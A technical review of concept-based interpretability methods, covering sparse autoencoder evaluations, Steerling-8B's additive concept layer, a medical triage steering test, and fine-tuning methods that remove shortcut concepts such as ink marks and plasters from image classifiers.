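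A learned concept can be consistent even if it combines two things. One that responds only to veils with ink beside them would highlight similar regions every time and could score very well. Its contribution would be exact, but it wouldn't show whether the network used the veil, the ink or both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations don't guarantee interpretable concepts, and some of their concepts got low ratings. An automatic naming tool gave sensible labels such as "jerseys" to several concepts in the basketball example, but it called the limb concept "flexible".

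Recent studies of sparse autoencoders give further reason for caution. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) trained 27 of them on vision models, and they reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. To test whether their features were understandable, the study had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a feature represents and predict where it would be active in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was below 0.45 for every autoencoder. Captions lose visual detail, which may explain part of the low correlation. But the common measures of autoencoder quality mostly did not agree with this test or with each other.

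A good interpretability score may be weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has learned the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

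A better test changes one property of an image and checks whether the right concept responds. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of synthetic images, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. They matched autoencoder features to human labels, then checked whether the matched features switched on or off with the property. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number. The same test would suit FaCT, whose thousands of concepts have so far been evaluated only with consistency measures, human ratings and deletion tests.

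## Additive concept layers in language models

FaCT splits an image's class scores into sums. A language model produces far more scores, because it computes one for every possible token (a word or part of a word) at each position in a text. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters, has a concept layer that splits each of these scores into an exact sum. Madsen and colleagues described its design and training in a technical report that Guide Labs announced in June 2026.

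### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Steerling learned to write by filling in tokens that had been blanked out of its training texts. For each blank, its main layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The output layer has 4,096 weights for each of about 100,000 tokens. To score a token, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The concept layer sits just before the output layer and splits the hidden state into three parts:

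h = known part + unknown part + remainder

The known part comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which is its concept score, and a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels and the model learns them itself. The remainder is what is left of h after subtracting the known and unknown parts.

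In an example with invented numbers, h is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "ambulance" are (2, 1), so the token's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

| Part | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| One known concept | 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| One unknown concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Remainder | (1.2, 0.2) | 2.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

The contributions add up because the output layer only multiplies and adds, so it gives the same result whether it is applied to h or to the three parts separately. They would still add up if the concept activations were wrong, because the model defines the remainder as whatever the concepts leave out of h. For example, if the known concept had an activation of 0, the remainder would grow to (2.2, 0.2) and contribute 4.6, and the total would still be 7, so the exact total is not evidence that the concepts are right.

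### The losses

Training needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, far too many for people to label. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into named concepts, and trained a smaller model to label everything else. The language model that supplied the tags also rated how well the smaller model's labels fitted their passages, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Madsen and colleagues treat these labels as correct during training, so the concepts can reproduce the labelling model's mistakes.

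Three losses accompany the ordinary loss for filling in tokens, all with the same weight:

- The concept loss compares activations with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the loss first combines the activations at the passage's blanked-out tokens into one probability that the concept appears at least once. Activations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.72.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the known part that the labels imply. If the known activations also match the labels, a perfect match leaves no remainder.
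- The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. It adjusts only the unknown concepts.

One high activation of a concept anywhere in a passage satisfies the concept loss, so the concept may contribute at the wrong word even when the label for the passage is right.

Madsen and colleagues applied dropout to the remainder, randomly removing some of it during training, because the model could otherwise leave most of h there. They set the rate at 10% during pretraining (the first 1.2 trillion tokens) and 30% during mid-training (a further 150 billion).

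At the start of training, they also computed the known part of the output layer's input from the labels instead of from the model's own activations. This limits concept leakage, as independent training does in a concept bottleneck model. The share of cases that used labels fell to 50% over the first half of pretraining and to zero during mid-training, since a model in use has no labels.

A test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters suggests that feeding in labels during training helps concept directions match their names. For each concept, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the name fit the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The average rating reached about 3.7 when labels were still used half the time, but it stalled near 2.6 when their use fell to zero during pretraining. The tested model performed just as well on language tasks in both cases.

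### The cost and the share that concepts carry

On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, and five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%.

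These figures don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence for large models is limited, because the small models with the layer covered only a 31-fold range of computing power, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. The layer also makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

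Forcing everything through the concepts lowers accuracy more, so Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder. When they removed it from a small model, the model's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short text fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the four endings would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

The share of a prediction that passes through concepts is the sum of the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts, divided by the sum for those two parts and the remainder. In the "ambulance" example, this is 4.4 ÷ 7, or 63%. The table shows this share for Steerling, along with the match between names and tokens and the value of the independence loss.

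| After | Share from known and unknown concepts | Match with names (1–5) | Independence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 85.1% | 3.73 | 1.907 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 3.77 | 1.546 |
| Instruction training | 89.3% | 3.81 | 2.863 |

The remainder's share therefore fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. But the measure combines known concepts, which have names, with unknown ones, which don't, so the other 89.3% could come almost entirely from either. An unknown concept is little more useful than the remainder to someone who wants an explanation in words. The independence loss also rose during instruction training, which means the known and unknown parts overlapped more.

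Even a small remainder can decide which token the model writes. Suppose concepts contribute 9.0 to the score of "ambulance" and 9.1 to that of "appointment", while the remainder contributes 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. Concepts make up at least 90% of each score and favour "appointment", but "ambulance" has the higher total, 10.0 to 9.6. An auditor should therefore explain the difference between the scores of two competing tokens as well as the score of the chosen one.

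### What an exact sum leaves open

A concept's contribution depends both on what activates the concept and on which tokens its direction favours. The concept's name can accurately describe one of these but not the other. Madsen and colleagues give an example of concept leakage in which the activation of a "sports" concept also carries information about gender.

Their checks on names don't rule this out. The ratings in the table cover only the tokens that a concept favours. In a human study, eight annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages labelled with a concept, and rated possible names for 34 concepts. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but it isn't evidence about Steerling's activations, which the study didn't use.

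The losses also don't determine how credit is divided among the known concepts. Suppose "allergic reaction" and "emergency care" have directions A and B and always have the same activation k. Together they contribute kA + kB to the known part. Adding a list of numbers v to A and subtracting it from B gives k(A + v) + k(B − v), which is the same sum. The output and all the losses would be unchanged, but credit for "ambulance" could move from one concept to the other. The independence loss can't prevent this because it compares only the known part as a whole with the unknown part. In real text the two concepts sometimes appear separately, which limits such shifts, but a list of 33,732 concepts probably contains near-duplicates.

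An auditor can check a concept's contribution by changing its activation, but must hold the remainder fixed. In the "ambulance" example, setting the known concept to 0 then lowers the score from 7 to 5, as its contribution predicts. If the software recomputes the remainder afterwards, the remainder absorbs what was removed and the score stays at 7. With the remainder fixed, the change in score always matches the contribution, as in any linear concept layer, so a real test has to change the text, for example by deleting the sentence that mentions an allergic reaction.

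### A medical triage test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave it 400 descriptions of patients and messages about them, and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged that 144 did, and Steerling caught 51 of these.

The concept experiment's main results come from 200 cases written by a doctor, in which Steerling had caught 47 of 132 hazards and missed 85. Basu and colleagues overwrote the activations of 20 concepts at every position in the text, then checked which answers changed:

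| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from correct cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Setting the hazard concepts to zero did more harm than good, and its effect was not statistically different from suppressing random concepts. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. Their conclusion is reasonable, and it is a serious warning to anyone who plans to repair a model's answers by editing its concepts. The result is much weaker evidence about whether Steerling's attributions are faithful.

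The first reason is the choice of concepts. For each case, Basu and colleagues used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between caught and missed hazards. They ignored the direction of the difference, so some "hazard concepts" may have been more active when Steerling missed a hazard. The differences were also tiny, with average activations of 0.053 in caught cases and 0.051 in missed ones. Basu and colleagues did not consider the concepts' names or their contributions to the answer when selecting them. If those 20 concepts contribute almost nothing, a faithful explanation would give them almost no credit, and would lead us to expect the edit to fail.

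Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute little, because 99.92% of all activations were below 0.01. But a message about one patient should involve only a few of 33,732 topics, and the other 0.08% amounts to about 27 active concepts per case. The size of a contribution also depends on the concept's direction, so activations alone don't determine how much the concepts matter.

Chance may explain many of the changed answers. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers by sampling each token according to its probability, and they mention turning sampling off only for some experiments on another model. If an edit only prompted a fresh answer, and every hazard had the same 36% chance of detection, about 30 of the 85 missed hazards would be detected and about 30 of the 47 correct detections would be lost. The results for random concepts, 26 and 29, are close to this. Real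 cases differ in difficulty, so fresh answers would probably change somewhat fewer results. Rerunning the unedited model would have shown how many.

The scoring adds more noise. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call your doctor" or "emergency room". Advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't count, but a sentence telling someone not to call 911 would have. A revised list of phrases raised Steerling's detections from 51 to 62 of 144. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't bias the comparison because it treats edited and unedited answers alike. That is true of the average effect, but an individual answer can still switch from wrong to right when only its wording changes.

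The same phrase-based scoring did detect an effect when Basu and colleagues steered a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, along the direction that separated the hazards it caught from those it missed. At the highest strength, steering corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections.

Steerling may have had little recoverable ability to tell hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of all hazards but also 30% of harmless cases, so its answers barely distinguished the two. The study's evidence that a model can encode knowledge that its answers don't reflect came from Qwen, where a probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

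Basu and colleagues cite Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February announcement of the base model, which had no instruction training. Such a model continues a text and may not follow a request to assess a patient. The later instruction-trained version might do better, but its scores on general tests are not strong evidence that it would triage well. The concept library is general, with about 8% of its concepts in medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe it as medical.

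### Guide Labs' own steering results

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes the kind of repair that failed in the triage test. An auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppresses them while the model runs. Stopping a model from discussing a topic is probably easier than correcting its medical judgement, so the repair could work here.

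Madsen and colleagues' figures are for the opposite task, making the model write about a chosen concept. They add the concept's direction to the hidden state in a series of layers before the concept layer. A language model then rates how strongly the text expresses the concept and how well it reads, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low. The results for the pretrained model are averages over 72 random concepts.

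| Model and method | Concept expressed | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brings out the concept, but the text reads worse than when the prompt describes the concept. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering in pretraining, which meant the edits failed their own validity condition. Raising concepts to 1.0 in the triage test had a similar problem, since the highest activation in any of the 400 cases was 0.63.

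Mid-training included four short phases of training with steering. One loss raised a concept's activation whenever its direction was injected, and another raised the scores of words typical of that concept. In a shorter trial run, this training increased the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving text quality.

Training the model to respond to injected concept directions makes steering more useful but weakens it as evidence about attribution. If the model has learned to write about allergies when someone injects the "allergy" direction, then steering it this way doesn't show that the same concept was responsible when the model mentioned an allergy without steering.

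Suppressing a concept also differs from removing its contribution. A concept's contribution to a token's score can be negative, so subtracting the concept raises that score. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method therefore lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept favours, and also pushes the earlier layers away from the concept. It can succeed even if the concept's original contribution was small.

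To test attributions in the triage task, an auditor could choose concepts by how much they contribute to the words that decide the answer, such as "ambulance" over "appointment". The auditor would then remove the symptom matching the leading concept from the message, and compare the change in those words' scores with the change after removing an irrelevant detail of the same length. Scoring the words directly would avoid both the random draws and the list of phrases.

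## Training a network to stop using a biased concept

The marketed melanoma network does respond to ink, so an explanation that credits ink is right, and the network needs repair. One repair is to retrain it on images in which ink is unrelated to the diagnosis. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that removing a known spurious correlation from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising a model for using it, because a model that stops using a wrong reason doesn't necessarily learn a right one. But Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, point out that correcting the data usually means retraining the whole network, and that cleaning the images either takes a lot of work or leaves fewer to train on.

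Fine-tuning takes less compute. The developer trains the finished network for a few more epochs, with an extra loss term that grows with the network's response to the unwanted concept.

### Penalising the response to a concept direction

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, build this extra loss from a concept activation vector. Their concept loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and the gradient of the classification loss at the same layer:

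total loss = classification loss + λ · |cos(gradient, concept direction)|

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the direction for ink is (1, 0). The cosine is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and it falls to zero if training changes the gradient to (0, 4). The concept loss is the absolute value of the cosine, so training does not reward the opposite bias. But the cosine ignores the size of the response. A gradient of (3, 40) has a concept loss of only 0.07, although its response to ink is the same as that of (3, 4).

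A biased network is a poor source for a concept's direction. Gupta and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, such as red for every 0, and fitted a "red" direction in its activations. The direction's cosine similarity with the activations for plain red patches was −0.023, so it hardly detected red.

They therefore used DINO, a vision model trained on a large image collection without labels, as a teacher. They trained a small network on 50 to 150 example pictures to translate DINO's activations into those of the biased network (the student). They then took the concept direction from the translated activations, where the similarity with red patches was 0.287.

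Gupta and colleagues also replaced the classification loss inside the cosine. They clustered each class's activations and instead used an image's average squared distance from its class's cluster centres. A low concept loss therefore reflects distances inside the network and doesn't by itself show that the final score ignores colour.

These are accuracies on test images where the shortcut no longer works. The results in the last column come from adding an existing penalty on the pixels that influence the output.

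| Task | Original network | Concept loss, no teacher | Concept loss, teacher | Teacher and pixel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colours reversed | 0.1% | 27.0% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Digits, textures randomised | 11.2% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| Digits with misleading grey patches | 52.8% | 87.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Men and women, ages reversed | 56.9% | 59.4% | 63.0% | – |

Using the teacher improves accuracy in every row. On the coloured digits, the network gets half right, compared with 31.0% for the best earlier method. That is still far below the roughly 99% accuracy of ordinary networks on plain handwritten digits. The gain was only six points in the last row, where networks had learned from photographs of young women and old men.

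Gupta and colleagues also report that TCAV scores for the unwanted concepts fell, from 0.52 to 0.21 for colour and from 0.78 to 0.13 for age. This is weak evidence of success, because a concept with no consistent effect scores near 0.5, and 0.13 may mean that age now pushes the output the other way. The original colour score is no more informative, since 0.52 suggests that colour had no consistent effect, yet that network got nearly every recoloured digit wrong.

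The teacher must have learned the concept and must represent it separately from the class. When Gupta and colleagues used small teachers trained on coloured digits, the student's accuracy was 40.5% if 5% of the teacher's training images were biased and 23.2% if 90% were. The second figure is lower than the accuracy without a teacher. With a teacher trained only on grey digits, without any coloured examples, the student's accuracy was 23.6%.

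Dreyer and colleagues' method, RR-ClArC, penalises the class score's response directly:

penalty = (gradient of the class score · concept direction)²

If a melanoma score is 2a + 0.6b, where a is the strength of the veil and b is the strength of the ink, the gradient is (2, 0.6). With an ink direction of (0, 1), the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to the one where they fitted the direction, because training those layers further could change what the direction represents. They can also limit the penalty to one class. A network can then stop using camera timestamps to recognise tench, a kind of fish, but still use similar numerals to recognise digital clocks.

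To test the method, they planted an artefact in one class of the training images and later added it to every test image. These are accuracies for a 16-layer network:

| Artefact | Original, clean images | Original, with artefact | Corrected, clean images | Corrected, with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness, hand x-rays | 78.8% | 49.8% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| Timestamp, everyday photographs | 68.7% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% |
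| Hidden message in pixel values, skin images | 76.2% | 34.9% | 74.3% | 57.0% |

The correction almost eliminated the response to brightness. An older method that penalises chosen pixels had no effect there, because brightness covers the whole image and there is no specific region to penalise. The correction worked less well on the skin images, where the corrected network still lost 17 points when the artefact was present.

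### Correcting a concept explanation

A developer can also tell the network which concepts its explanation should have credited. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) does this with a two-part model. The first part turns a picture of geometric objects into a table of each object's shape, size, colour and material, and the second classifies the picture from the table. To explain a decision, the method gradually raises the table's entries from zero to their actual values, averages the slope of the class score with respect to each entry along the way, and multiplies that average by the entry's value. A user marks the entries that should matter, and training penalises the squared difference between those marks and the explanation.

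In one of their datasets, a large cube and a large cylinder define the first of three classes. The cube is always grey in the training pictures but has a random colour in the test pictures. The table shows accuracy on test pictures without such shortcuts, for this dataset and a larger one with seven classes. For comparison, Stammer and colleagues corrected the heatmaps of an ordinary image classifier.

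| Model | Three classes, before | Three classes, after | Seven classes, before | Seven classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, corrected heatmaps | 70.3% | 70.8% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| Table-based model, corrected concepts | 81.7% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

A heatmap can show that the cube matters but not that its colour shouldn't matter, which probably explains the tiny gain in the first row for three classes. The corrected heatmaps did focus better on the right objects.

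The gains in the second row came from simulated users who supplied the complete rule for each class. An auditor who knows only that grey is a shortcut can only tell the model to ignore it. When Stammer and colleagues gave the model that single instruction, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but a developer who checked only the class with the known fault would have missed this drop.

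### When the direction is misaligned

The penalty depends on an accurate concept direction. In the clinic's photographs, ink and veil occur together, so a direction meant for ink might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For the score 2a + 0.6b, the penalty is then (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6)² = 2.82. To reduce it to zero while keeping the weight of 2 on the veil, the network would have to give ink a weight of −1.5. Ink would then lower the melanoma score, and the network could miss melanomas that a surgeon had marked. The network could instead reduce the penalty by relying less on the veil, which is the evidence it should use.

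Dreyer and colleagues measured misalignment by adding an artefact to images and comparing the average change in activations with the fitted direction. For the 16-layer network, directions from ordinary classifiers had cosine similarities below 0.6 with this change. Signal-CAVs scored above 0.9 and led to the best corrections. With yes-or-no labels, a signal-CAV points from the average activations without the concept to the average with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise found that a classifier's direction can pick up noisy neurons, while a pattern-based direction like the signal-CAV uses neurons related to the concept.

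Averages can also mislead when two features tend to occur together. In the clinic's photographs, moles with more ink tend to have a stronger veil, so with a correlation of 0.9 the signal-CAV would point along (0.9, 1). Comparing marked and unmarked moles with the same diagnosis should reduce this error. If a developer can add the artefact to an image, measuring the alignment before training is worthwhile, because heatmaps often looked equally sensible for good and bad directions.

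### When the attribution falls but the reliance remains

A network can reduce the penalty to zero and still use the shortcut. Suppose ink raises two units in a layer by the same amount, b, and the score includes 0.6 times the first unit. A classifier can detect ink from the first unit alone, so the fitted direction may be (1, 0). Fine-tuning can then move the weight of 0.6 to the second unit, which lowers the penalty from 0.36 to zero, but ink still adds 0.6·b to the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) observed this kind of change in a synthetic model and on bird photographs, where models penalised along one direction rebuilt the spurious feature in a perpendicular one.

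Dreyer and colleagues' skin experiment may be another case. After correction, the 16-layer network's TCAV score for the hidden message was 0.49, almost the value for a concept with no consistent effect. Yet adding the message cut accuracy from 74.3% to 57.0%. The message overwrites the lowest three bits of each pixel value, so lost detail may explain part of the fall. TCAV ignores the size of a response, which is a reason not to rely on it here.

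*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) provides more general evidence by comparing training methods that use explanations. Losses that constrain attributions mostly made the explanations look more plausible. They were less effective and less consistent at making networks robust to changes in the shortcut. The paper relates this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. One method, VisFIS*, did shift networks from the shortcut towards the object in the foreground, so the failure isn't inevitable.

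### Shortcuts based on a missing concept

A network can also treat the absence of a concept as evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. A negative weight produces this effect if something else activates the neuron when the concept is missing.

Additive explanations easily hide evidence that comes from a concept's absence. If a malignancy score is 3 − 3·p, where p is 1 for an image with a coloured plaster and 0 for one without, the plaster contributes zero to the score of an image without one. The explanation includes the 3 points in the constant and doesn't connect them to the missing plaster.

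Hesse and colleagues found the effect throughout networks trained on ImageNet. They pasted image patches that strongly suppress a channel into pictures that normally activate it. In a 50-layer network, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in the final layer responded significantly less with these patches than with random ones. The effect on predictions was smaller. When they prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, suppressing patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random patches changed 3.5%.

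To find concepts whose absence the network treats as evidence for a class, they compute attributions for that class on images of other classes. For example, if the network treats a missing plaster as a sign of cancer, then on an image of a benign mole with a plaster, the attribution for "malignant" should be negative at the plaster.

They used this in a debiasing experiment on skin images. Every benign training image had a coloured plaster, and no malignant one did. One network was trained without correction. A second was trained with a penalty on the plaster's attribution for "benign", as in earlier methods. A third was trained with that penalty and another on the plaster's attribution for "malignant", measured on the same benign images. The last two columns give accuracy after the plasters were moved from the benign images to the malignant ones.

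| Correction | Attribution on plaster, biased images | Average accuracy, no plasters | Benign, without plaster | Malignant, with plaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 51% | 4% | 0% |
| Presence only | 8% | 77% | 66% | 17% |
| Presence and absence | 7% | 81% | 74% | 43% |

Correcting for presence alone reduced the measured attribution by four fifths, but the network still misclassified 83% of malignant images with a plaster. It had stopped using the plaster as evidence for "benign" but still used it as evidence against "malignant", which affects the decision in the same way. Including absences in the penalty brought a large improvement but roughly doubled the computation.

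The third network still seems to have much of the bias. It correctly classified 88% of malignant images without a plaster but only 43% with one. Some of that drop could come from the plaster being an unfamiliar object on a malignant image, and Hesse and colleagues didn't report how the network trained without plasters handled such images. They conclude that the bias was removed, because the third network matched that network's 81% accuracy.

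### Removing the artefact and moving it

A developer should therefore judge a correction by its accuracy on images that the shortcut would misclassify. Testing on images without the artefact helps, but in the plaster experiment it made the presence-only correction look nearly complete, with 77% accuracy against a possible 81%. The correction's failure became clear only after moving the plaster to images of the other class.

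For the melanoma network, this means measuring accuracy separately on benign moles and melanomas, each with and without ink marks. Accuracy on marked benign moles shows whether ink still causes false alarms, while accuracy on marked melanomas shows whether the correction went too far and made ink count against cancer. Comparing photographs of the same moles with and without added ink helps separate the ink's effect from other differences between the groups.

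In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on nine small image datasets by their average accuracy over such groups. RR-ClArC came second overall. It raised the average from 55.3% to 81.3% on tissue images whose colour depended on the hospital, but made no improvement on a version of that dataset with a different mix of groups (75.4% before and 75.1% after). It was also very sensitive to its settings. On images of ovarian follicles, it reached 79.8% with correct labels for the shortcut, but with labels that the researchers inferred by grouping images with similar heatmaps it reached 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

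Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes the training data instead of penalising a direction. An image generator alters each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This method had the highest average on six of the nine datasets, but the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, used in place of a human expert.

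Delzer and Bender deliberately made the shortcuts strong and the data scarce, so in most datasets the images used to choose settings included only two from each rare group. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of classifying both correctly. If a developer tries 20 equally poor settings with independent results, there is an over 99% chance that at least one will look perfect on that group. To trust the result, a clinic that marks most melanomas would need to collect many images of marked benign moles and unmarked melanomas, and keep some of them out of both training and choosing settings.
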